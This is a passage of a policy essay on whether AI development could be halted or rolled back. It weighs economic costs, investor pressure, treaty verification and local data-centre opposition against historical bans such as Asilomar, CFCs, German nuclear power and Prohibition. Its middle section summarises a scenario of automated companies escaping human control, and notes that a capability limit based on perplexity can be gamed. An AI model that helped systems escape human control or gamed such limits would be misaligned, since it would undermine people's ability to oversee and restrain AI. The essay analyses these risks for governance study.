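But a copy of a model's weights is the model itself, unlike Fuchs's description of the bomb, so someone who downloads it needs none of its makers' skill to run it. The surviving copies can also write programs and explain published methods, so they could help newcomers relearn how to build models. Uninvention therefore seems less likely for AI than for nuclear weapons, unless the copies disappear too.

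A halt doesn't require anyone to forget how to train AI models, because training a new leading model also takes an enormous number of chips. Similarly, MacKenzie considers control of uranium and plutonium essential however much skill decays. He compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows people down, perhaps for long enough that inspectors would notice them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, goes further, arguing that lasting disarmament means unmaking a whole system, including its materials, skills and institutions and what the weapons mean to people. On either view, a halt can begin while the knowledge survives, but somebody has to go on enforcing it.

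### What stands in the way of a halt

Lost skills and reliance on AI are obstacles to a rollback but not to a halt, because a halt would stop the training of more capable models and leave existing ones in use. A hospital that can't read its X-rays without AI would keep using it. Other obstacles, such as the money that companies have already committed, may make a halt impossible.

Published weights make a complete rollback impossible for as long as copies exist. They also weaken a halt on new uses, because anyone with a copy can adapt it to a new job without permission. They weaken a halt on training more capable models much less. People can improve their copies somewhat, but a large advance would probably need the kind of data centre that governments can find.

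A halt wouldn't by itself keep a later rollback possible, though, because experienced people would continue to retire. Some people would have to keep practicing the work without AI. The Polish clinics arranged this by accident, because they used AI on some days and not others. Their doctors may have lost some skill, but every week each clinic had someone who had recently done a colonoscopy without AI.

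## Investment, rivalry between states and organised opposition

A government could ban the training of more capable AI without first retraining doctors, but it would face financial and political difficulties. Investors might pull out of the country, other countries might continue the training, and the proposal might never come to a vote.

### Investors who punish a law before it passes

In "The Market as Prison" (1982), reprinted in Ferguson and Rogers's *The Political Economy*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom asked how someone could design a society that nobody could easily change. His solution was to make every attempt at reform automatically trigger a punishment, without anyone deciding whether the reform deserved it. He couldn't see how to build this into schools, churches or trade unions, but he thought that markets already work this way.

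A government can't order companies to invest and hire the way it orders officials to do their jobs, so it has to make investing and hiring worth their while. If a reform threatens profits, managers cut back and people lose their jobs, even if the managers only want to look after their own firms and don't mean to punish anybody. Voters then tend to throw out the officials who proposed the reform, while the managers stay. Since managers plan ahead, the cutbacks can begin as soon as people start debating a reform. In Lindblom's town, a chemical plant released fumes that irritated people's eyes, and the authorities hesitated to stop it for fear that the plant would move to another state.

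If a party that promised to halt AI took the lead in the polls, investors might sell their shares in chipmakers, developers might postpone data centres, and builders might lose work months before the election. The party's support could then collapse even without any lobbying.

But Lindblom's neighbours wanted the plant to keep producing, with cleaner air, so its departure would have been a pure loss to them. People who want a halt want companies to stop investing in more capable AI, so investors who withdraw at the first hint of a ban partly achieve its aim. Builders and pension savers still get hurt, but some of the "punishment" is the policy's intended effect. Lindblom's argument applies better to milder measures, such as a tax on AI profits, because their supporters want the industry to keep operating and pay the tax.

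Lindblom also wrote that change is "repressed, not wholly stopped". Businesses learn to live with rules that they said would ruin them, and governments can soften a reform with tax breaks or loan guarantees. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises Lindblom's larger conclusion that democracy has only arisen alongside markets, yet no market society can be fully democratic. If that is right, any inability to stop AI would stem partly from limits on democracy that long predate AI. Farrelly himself thinks a society should push a reform through when its likely benefits outweigh the likely punishment.

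### The valley of transition

People may abandon a change partway even if they are sure it would eventually leave them better off. Przeworski (1980), in *Material interests, class compromise and socialism*, imagines workers whose living standards fall when they begin a transition to socialism, then recover and finally overtake what capitalism would have provided. He calls the dip the "valley of transition". He argues that if workers want their material welfare to improve continually and are free to vote, they either won't enter the valley or won't reach the other side.

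The valley exists partly because owners who expect to lose their profits stop replacing worn-out machines and send their money abroad. Przeworski quotes an Italian industrialist who thought, on the eve of the 1976 elections, that people like him should have stayed and fought, but whose money was already in Switzerland. Another reason is that nobody knows how to run the new system, because workers have lost the ability to run production themselves and would have to relearn it by trial and error.

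The argument applies to any change that does harm before it brings benefits. A rollback would start with a similar period of losses, while people relearned work that AI had taken over. A halt would require no relearning, but it would still frighten investors.

Przeworski deliberately assumes that workers care only about their material welfare, though he allows that a wish for free time or for autonomy at work might lead them to reject capitalism anyway. He concludes that voters won't accept a temporary fall in living standards for the sake of a higher income later. That leaves open whether they would accept one for another reason. Most people who want to stop AI are not hoping to get richer. Someone who fears that AI will kill her children may put up with a few bad years, as countries have done in wartime.

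### How much Americans would lose if the boom ended

The short-term economic loss from a halt looks fairly small at the moment, at least in the United States. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. He then used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom.

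By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about one percentage point of that was spent on imported equipment, which adds to output in the countries that make it, not in the United States. The construction boom by itself had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes households feel richer and spend more, the increase was 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year ($600 for each American).

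In the model, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower the year after if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains. Furman calls this "nothing resembling a recession". American output fell by about 4% in the recession that began in 2007. The effect is small partly because the economy was already near full employment when the boom arrived. Higher interest rates then held back other investment, such as housing, which could recover somewhat if data centre construction stopped.

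Even a small yearly cost can make a halt politically difficult if people take a long time to recover it. Suppose a halt costs each person $600 a year for three years and then makes each person $300 a year better off, perhaps because fewer people lose their jobs to AI. Each person would be $1,800 down after three years and would need six more years to break even. If elections came four and eight years after the halt began, voters would still be $1,500 down at the first and $300 down at the second. Few politicians would choose to face elections on those terms. The $300 and the three years are invented figures.

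The real valley may be deeper than Furman's. His model treats a crash as a boom in reverse, while real crashes often involve defaults and panic, and he stresses that it is only one model. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that five large technology companies will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding the cash from their operations for the first time. They and their partners increasingly rely on leases, private loans and companies set up to hold the debt. These arrangements make it harder to see who owes what, so a halt might bring down lenders that people don't usually think of as AI companies.

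Furman also leaves out whatever AI adds to productivity, an omission that matters for a rollback but hardly at all for a halt. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based mostly on analysis done in June 2026, concludes that the effects on productivity and the labour market appear small so far. Withdrawing AI could still be disastrous for a particular bank or hospital, but these national findings don't support the idea that the American economy as a whole would collapse without it.

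A halt wouldn't end the whole boom, though. Companies would still want data centres to run the models they already have, so Furman's simulation of a complete reversal overstates this part of the loss.

Rolling back AI is becoming more disruptive. Van Nieuwerburgh expects about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, averaging 3.6% of GDP a year, which would be larger relative to the economy than the American railway boom. If data centre spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, it would add 0.7% to GDP by the end of 2028 in Furman's model, more than twice its contribution now. Expectations about AI could also make a rollback more disruptive. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to take over. A profession may therefore be short of people several years before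 AI can do its work.

### Anthropic's promises to pay

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. This is more than four times what Furman thinks the whole AI boom adds to American output in a year.

The comparison is misleading because the commitments stretch over two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and that most of the longer-term payments fall after 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total carries conditions or termination rights, which leaves about $682 billion without them.

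Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a halt. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due, and it also has salaries and other bills to pay. It could still get through the first year, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Later years would be harder because competitors would catch up with models that nobody was allowed to improve, and prices would probably fall. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

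The $895 billion is not what a halt would cost, because most of it has not been spent. If Anthropic never pays a power company for electricity in 2035, the company loses a customer, but the country still has the electricity. Society would lose the value of half-finished buildings and specialised factories that nobody could put to another use, and it would bear any damage that spread through the lenders.

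The promises matter more as a source of opposition to a halt. Landlords, chipmakers, power companies and banks that expect a share of $895 billion have a good reason to fight one, and most of them don't make AI. But the state can restrict a company despite such interests. In June 2026, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks.

### Competition and the appearance of inevitability

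People often talk about AI as if it had its own momentum. Allan Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) explains how competition could give technology this appearance. A group can choose whatever technology it likes, but if the choice makes it poorer or weaker than its neighbours, they may conquer it, buy it or outgrow it. Others copy the winners. Eventually the surviving societies all use the more competitive technology, and it looks as if the technology had dictated the result. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism. He thinks it fits best over long periods and large areas, while studies of one workshop or one town tend to find people making real choices.

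If competition makes a technology hard to refuse, people can regain the choice wherever they can limit competition, so the argument supports the case for a halt as well as the case against it. A law can limit competition among companies in one country. Among countries, it would take a treaty, or one country having such a large lead that it could slow down with little risk.

AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus, lists among its main findings that Anthropic won't slow the most advanced AI on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself. A company selling shares has good reason to emphasise that it will keep up. But Anthropic wants any slowing to cover the whole industry, which is what a firm would say if the obstacle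 to slowing were strategic.

*TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, catalogues ways AI could harm whole societies. Its "production web" story describes where competition between companies could lead. In the story, companies adopt software that advises their managers, then let it make more of the decisions. The most automated companies negotiate and build faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually they can mine, build and generate power without outside suppliers. People realise that the companies are pursuing production at humanity's expense, but by then nobody can stop them, because the factories are everywhere, are well defended and supply people's basic needs.

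The production web is a story that shows how competition alone could leave people unable to stop AI, without anyone intending it and without any single company being to blame. But its ending depends on governments doing very little during the years when the web still needs building permits, grid connections and courts that enforce its contracts. The AI industry of 2026 needs all of these, and it buys its chips from a small number of suppliers. One sign to watch is whether automated companies still need things that a government can refuse them.

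One proposed remedy is to give everybody a personal AI representative that bargains for them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that such representatives would solve collective action problems. The ten translation agencies that would all prefer a world without AI translation show why he may be right. An AI adviser that faithfully served one agency would tell it to keep using AI for as long as the others might, because that is the agency's better option, and all ten agencies would get the same advice. The advisers could make it easier to draft a joint contract and find signatories, but someone would still have to enforce it, and no court can reliably enforce agreements between states.

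### A treaty that inspectors can check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for a halt, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and AI training above a fixed amount of computation. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. People could keep using current AI applications. The draft therefore proposes something close to a halt, with no rollback.

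A state will keep such a treaty if cheating is a bad bet. Let g be what it expects to gain from secret training that nobody discovers, L what it loses if others catch it, and q the chance that they do. Cheating is the worse bet when

q > g / (g + L)

If leaders think a secret superintelligence would be worth as much as they would lose by getting caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats to deter cheating. If leaders think it would be worth nine times that loss, inspectors need to catch more than 90%. Better inspection raises the chance of getting caught, and harsher sanctions raise the loss. Changing people's minds about AI can lower the gain leaders expect, because a government that expects to lose control of a superintelligence has little reason to build one in secret.

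Inspectors would have a great advantage because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. They would lose some of that advantage if researchers learned to train capable models with fewer chips. The institute thought in 2025 that its treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. It also acknowledged that the political will didn't exist. A draft treaty shows only that somebody has thought the problem through, but it does weaken the claim that rivalry between states rules out a halt. That claim is true only if verification is hopeless, and nobody has seriously tried it yet.

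On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

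As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct word a one in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20, and better models have lower perplexity. An agreement could require extra safeguards for any model below a set perplexity.

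Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He said a limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model far better at hacking or engineering without improving how well it predicts text, so a company at the limit could keep making its models more capable.

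The proposal would slow AI but not halt it. It is also voluntary, and leading companies may like a rule that stops others from overtaking them. But two fierce rivals who both favoured a common limit spent that week arguing over how to measure it, so competition evidently hasn't made the subject impossible to raise.

### Keeping a halt off the agenda

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), objected that political scientists such as Dahl looked for power only where people openly made decisions. Someone can also have power by keeping a threatening issue from coming up for decision. They describe a professor who decides to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting and then sits through it in silence. He may fear looking disloyal, or expect to be the only one who objects, or assume that his colleagues would bury the proposal in a committee. Anyone who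 studied only the votes would conclude that the faculty was content.

It is hard to tell a suppressed issue from one that nobody cares about. Matthew Crenson tried to in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against dirty air in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, waited until 1962, although the company had hardly campaigned against a law. Crenson's explanation was that people in Gary anticipated the company's displeasure, which is Lindblom's mechanism at the scale of one town. However, the two towns could have differed in many other ways.

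AI companies have used their political influence much more openly than U.S. Steel did. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The fund chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York, as an early target. Spending money against a candidate is open conflict, which Dahl would easily have recognised. A less visible effect is that other politicians may now decide to avoid the subject of AI. Most would lose little by doing so, because voters already rank AI near the bottom of their priorities.

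Supporters of the industry have also tried to keep AI regulation out of state legislatures, where it comes up most easily. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but it may discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

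The senators' 99 to 1 vote to protect the states' right to pass AI laws is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controls what politicians may decide. But few of those laws would halt AI, and a proposal for a halt could still fail quietly in all fifty states. Its supporters would learn more from introducing a bill and seeing who blocks it than from this vote.

### Towns that refuse data centres

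Opponents of AI have had their clearest successes against data centres. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026) reports that the surge in construction is "sparking heated opposition". Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, found that local opponents blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in roughly the next three months. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. That November, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity, after a campaign about power bills in which data centres featured heavily.

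These defeats are evidence against the more fatalistic versions of the claim. Some of the richest companies in history failed to get data centres built after a few hundred residents turned up at a council meeting. Lindblom's theory would have predicted that more towns would give in, since they were turning away investment and tax revenue. Towns fear a company's threat to go elsewhere less than they did when chemical companies made it, perhaps because data centres employ few people once they are finished.

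The blocked investment is small compared with expected construction. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, so the $18 billion of blocked projects would have paid for about two. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, the equivalent of more than 900 such campuses. Even the $98 billion would pay for only about twelve, and a delayed campus may still open.

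Companies that meet local opposition also go elsewhere or redesign their projects. Microsoft gave up a data centre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October 2025 after residents objected, and said it would look for another in the area. In August 2025, Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large data centre project, which would have given the project access to city water. The developer still planned to build on the site, which lay outside the city limits, but switched to a design that needed much less water.

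A company needs only one site to accept it, so opponents have to win at every possible site to stop it from building. If there are n possible sites and each refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ. When each site has a 90% chance of refusing, that chance is about 12% with 20 sites and about 0.5% with 50.

That calculation assumes that each town decides separately. A state moratorium blocks projects in hundreds of towns at once, and a national one would leave only foreign sites. Good sites are also scarcer than open land. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that reliable power, transmission lines and suitable land have become as important to the growth of AI as better models and chips, so losing a few well-connected sites sets developers back more than losing the same number of empty fields. Every refusal adds some delay and expense, even when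 the project moves elsewhere.

So far, local opposition has mostly moved AI data centres elsewhere and made AI somewhat more expensive. Many opponents only wanted the data centres built somewhere else, so their opposition shouldn't be counted as a failed attempt to halt AI. Their victories show that residents can defeat AI companies on questions that a local body has the authority to decide. Only a national government, or several acting together, would have the authority to order a halt.

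### Opposition that the scenarios leave out

Jedlička thinks that writers on gradual disempowerment consistently underrate such opposition. His paper of August 2026 concentrates on Kulveit and colleagues and on Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. He credits them with treating AI as part of society and not just as a machine, but thinks they extrapolate present trends and take present attitudes for granted. Another model he discusses rests on the explicit assumption of "no external disruptions" to AI's progress apart from limited resources, which he considers wildly unrealistic.

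Jedlička's argument starts from how people interpret events. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. In the same way, people will react to what they think AI is doing to them. If they blame it for layoffs, it hardly matters whether bad management was the true cause. Organisers can then turn a shared interpretation into strikes, sabotage or new political parties. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He adds that the workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

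He also expects people to divide over AI. Those whose jobs depend on it may form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", backed by money and political power, while people who have lost work or autonomy become their opponents. Psychology could drive both sides, as some people grow attached to AI companions and defend them, and others resist because they feel they are losing their freedom to choose. Countries will also respond differently. He thinks the European Union's labour protections may soften the shock, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly than an American government can.

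All this leads to what Jedlička calls a social singularity. Writers on AI use "singularity" for the point at which the technology starts to transform everything. Jedlička suggests that society may change abruptly before then, merely because people expect that point to arrive, and that their reaction may slow or stop AI. A prediction that AI is unstoppable could therefore defeat itself by frightening people into stopping it. Expectations work in the opposite direction in Lindblom's account, where investors who foresee a halt make it more painful.

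This is a strong criticism of any scenario in which people gradually lose power without resisting. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they might be unable to stop AI, because a revolt can happen and fail. Jedlička accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that crushing a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, and that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before anything interrupts it. He does not estimate how often opposition would win.

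Some of the mechanisms he describes also make a halt harder. The loyalist bloc grows as more firms come to depend on AI, so opponents who wait may face more voters who would lose from a halt. Differences between countries make it less likely that people everywhere lose their influence in the same way, and a country that adopts AI slowly may keep people who can work without it. But those differences also make it harder to agree on a worldwide halt, since one permissive country with enough chips could keep training models.

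Whether a revolt succeeds may depend largely on who polices it. Jedlička's historical examples come from periods when soldiers and police officers were human, so if he is right that opposition is coming, it matters a lot whether it arrives before or after AI systems take over policing. He also stresses that revolutions regularly surprise even their participants, so the small size of today's protests is weak evidence about how large they could become.

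## Technologies that societies have halted or reversed

If people have given up a useful technology even once, then the claim that they never can is false. But one such case is much weaker evidence that people could give up AI, because the conditions that made it possible may not hold for AI. For example, if a country gave up a chemical because another did the same job for the same price, its success is little evidence that people could give up something that has no replacement.

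Four past cases differ in ways that are relevant to halting or reversing AI. Biologists suspended some genetic experiments in 1974, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, Germany closed its nuclear power stations, and the United States banned alcohol but later repealed the ban.

### Seven months without certain experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into the gut bacterium E. coli. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop, and Mertz dropped the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that the instructor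 feared bacteria carrying a cancer gene could spread among people.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics they didn't already resist. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that multiply inside bacteria. Many scientists objected, but Berg and Singer (1995), who both helped organise the pause, recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone complied. Herzog and Parson (2016) make the same claim in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, but they cite Berg and Singer for it, so their study isn't independent confirmation.

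About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Despite objections from a minority, they decided to resume most of the paused recombinant DNA experiments under safety rules. They kept the pause for DNA from highly dangerous organisms and for experiments with more than ten litres of culture. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in July 1976 and began loosening them within months. By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments without a known accident, and most no longer fell under special regulation.

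The circumstances were about as favourable to a pause as they could be. The scientists doing the work wanted it themselves, and they worried that outsiders would impose something stricter if they did nothing. No hospital or company yet relied on the technique. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out that the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its money. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what a public can impose on an unwilling industry, since the public hadn't asked for it and there was hardly any industry.

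That soon changed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and one of the two named inventors co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, a San Francisco researcher who was racing to copy the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the researcher's team kept working with the resulting bacteria after discovering the breach, though they eventually destroyed them. An observer in one San Francisco laboratory reported that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building its genes artificially.

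Within three years, some biologists were breaking rules milder than the voluntary pause their profession had reportedly kept without exception. The main difference was that there was now money to be made. There is also money to be made in AI in 2026, which makes it much more like biology after Genentech than before it.

### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and put the bubbles in plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century, and they soon tightened the agreement. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996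 and poorer ones by 2010.

Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the Montreal Protocol has phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, and that scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by mid-century. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that the 2025 hole over Antarctica was the fifth smallest since 1992. The phase-out is the best evidence that the whole world can withdraw a technology already in people's homes.

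The small number of producers helped. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont resisted limits for years, accepted them in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It had substitutes to sell, and a ban would protect them from cheaper CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a country gained little by refusing to join. Poorer members could get money from the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet their obligations, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The treaty was in effect the kind of contract that the ten translation agencies needed, with terms that made it unattractive to be the only one not to sign.

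But hardly anyone had to give anything up, because refrigerators could run on other chemicals. Some of these were also harmful. HCFCs damage ozone too, though less, and IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that countries are still completing their phase-out after nearly four decades. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. The equivalent for AI would be replacing dangerous systems with safer ones. That would probably satisfy the American majority that prefers safety standards to a ban, but not anyone who wants people to do the work again.

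Compliance with the ozone treaty is also easier to check because banned gases drift past monitoring stations in other countries. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, atmospheric scientists used data from such stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 the increase had largely disappeared. A person running a downloaded AI model at home emits nothing that a foreign laboratory could detect.

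### Germany's reactors

In 2010 Germany's 17 nuclear reactors supplied about 22% of its electricity. Germans had protested against nuclear power since the 1970s. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase it out, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Within days of the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors off the grid. That June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The last three shut down on 15 April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

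It is hard to say how much protest contributed to the phase-out. The online discussion *Efficacy of AI activism* puts its influence at 10–30%, which is only an informed guess. Decades of campaigning had at least produced a plan that the government could return to after the accident, and a party committed to it.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant records to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors closed after Fukushima had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the total harm at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €40 to €100 for each person in Germany. Most of it came from deaths caused by air pollution from the extra coal.

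A rich democracy can therefore withdraw a working technology that supplies a fifth of its electricity, and accept the resulting losses for years. This is a problem for Przeworski's argument that voters won't accept a loss of welfare for a later benefit. But the loss was hard to see, because the power stayed on and nobody who died of heart disease in 2015 could have known that a reactor closure was the cause. If a country withdrew AI and its hospitals developed waiting lists as a result, everybody would know the cause.

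Germany's rivals also made withdrawal easier. France kept its reactors and sold Germany electricity, so Germany could use a neighbour's nuclear power while giving up its own. Germany also had only 17 reactors, which were easy to find. The four companies that ran them had a good claim to compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

Germany closed its last nuclear reactors after most of the public had stopped wanting it to. In an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34% thought it was right. The operators have been dismantling the reactors. Discussions of AI mostly concern the opposite case, in which the public wants a rollback and can't have one.

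The phase-out also helped create some substitutes for nuclear power. Karoline Rogge and Phil Johnstone (2017) surveyed German manufacturers of renewable energy equipment and found that the phase-out had encouraged them to spend more on innovation. A company is more likely to invest in a replacement if it believes that the old technology will be withdrawn. Similarly, a credible date for withdrawing AI from radiology might persuade medical students to train as radiologists.

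### A ban on alcohol that people evaded

The American temperance movement campaigned against alcohol for most of a century before it won. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and a year later it became illegal to make, sell or transport intoxicating drinks, though not to drink them. All but two of the 48 states eventually approved the amendment. Alcohol taxes had provided about 30% of federal revenue in 1910, but the income tax, introduced in 1913, allowed the government to do without them.

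Americans drank perhaps a third less for more than a decade under Prohibition, although it is usually said to have failed because people carried on drinking. The law forced the country's roughly 1,300 breweries to close or sell something else. No official recorded how much illegal alcohol people drank, so Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and similar figures. They concluded that it fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then climbed within several years to 60–70%.

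During Prohibition, alcohol production moved from large breweries to places the US government couldn't watch. Anyone with sugar, yeast and a cellar could make alcohol, and smugglers brought in more from Canada and the Caribbean. The government began with about 1,500 agents for the whole country. AI similarly runs both in data centres and on copies of models that people keep at home. Prohibition suggests that closing the data centres would sharply reduce AI use, but that use would later partly recover.

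The comparison with Prohibition makes AI look a bit too hard to stop in one respect, because a home distiller in 1925 could make whisky as strong as any distillery's, while a home computer runs only small models well. In another respect it may make AI look too easy to stop, because the models people can run at home improve every few months, unlike home-made whisky.

Many voters who supported the Prohibition amendment kept drinking or had expected light beer to stay legal. Legislatures took their support as a wish to eliminate alcohol, but many only wanted to close the saloons that other people used. Support weakened as gangs took over the trade, and during the Depression the government badly wanted the taxes and jobs back. A new amendment repealed the ban in December 1933, nearly 14 years after it began. Repeal came quickly once the public changed its mind, whereas Germans who changed their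 minds about nuclear power did not get a quick reversal.

The cases compare with AI as follows.

| Case | Who wanted it | How far society depended on it | Producers | Substitutes | What rivals did | Time to carry out | Did it last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading researchers | Hardly at all | A small profession, mostly with one funder | Other experiments | Joined the pause | Immediate | Seven months, then rules |
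| CFCs, 1987–2010 | Scientists, then governments, then the largest producer | Refrigeration, air conditioning, foam | A few large chemical companies | Yes, for most uses | Joined the treaty | 23 years | Yes, with some cheating |
| German nuclear power, 2011–23 | Protesters, then nearly all parties | 22% of electricity | 4 companies, 17 reactors | Coal, imports, renewables | Kept their reactors and sold electricity | 12 years | So far |
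| US alcohol, 1920–33 | Temperance movement, then 46 states | Habit, jobs, some tax revenue | About 1,300 breweries, then countless homes | Soft drinks, illegal alcohol | Smuggled it in | One year after ratification | Nearly 14 years |
| AI, 2026 | Most Americans want it slower; about a fifth prefer a temporary ban to strict rules | About a fifth of US firms use it; others rely on those firms | A few leading developers, countless holders of copies | People, where they still have the skills | Compete | Nobody has tried | – |

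### The cases that people remember

These four cases were chosen because they are instructive, not as a representative sample, and the same is true of most lists of technologies that people have given up. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, collects dozens of examples, from radiological weapons to a Soviet internet. Countries have started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. In a later online comment, Maas put his collection at about 160 candidates and said that many needed much more investigation.

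A list of successes isn't enough to work out how often restraint succeeds. A total of 160 successes would be a success rate of 80% if people had tried to stop 200 technologies, but less than 1% if they had tried to stop 20,000. Nobody has counted the attempts, and many of the cases on Maas's list didn't involve one. For example, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

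Maas thinks people remember the failures of restraint better than its successes. The weapons that arms control failed to prevent are well known, while weapons that nobody built get little attention. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He concludes that restraint is more common than it looks. He may well be right about general opinion, but people who write in favour of restraint tend to remember successes such as Asilomar and the ozone layer. Because these biases work in opposite directions, the true rate of restraint could be higher or lower than either side supposes.

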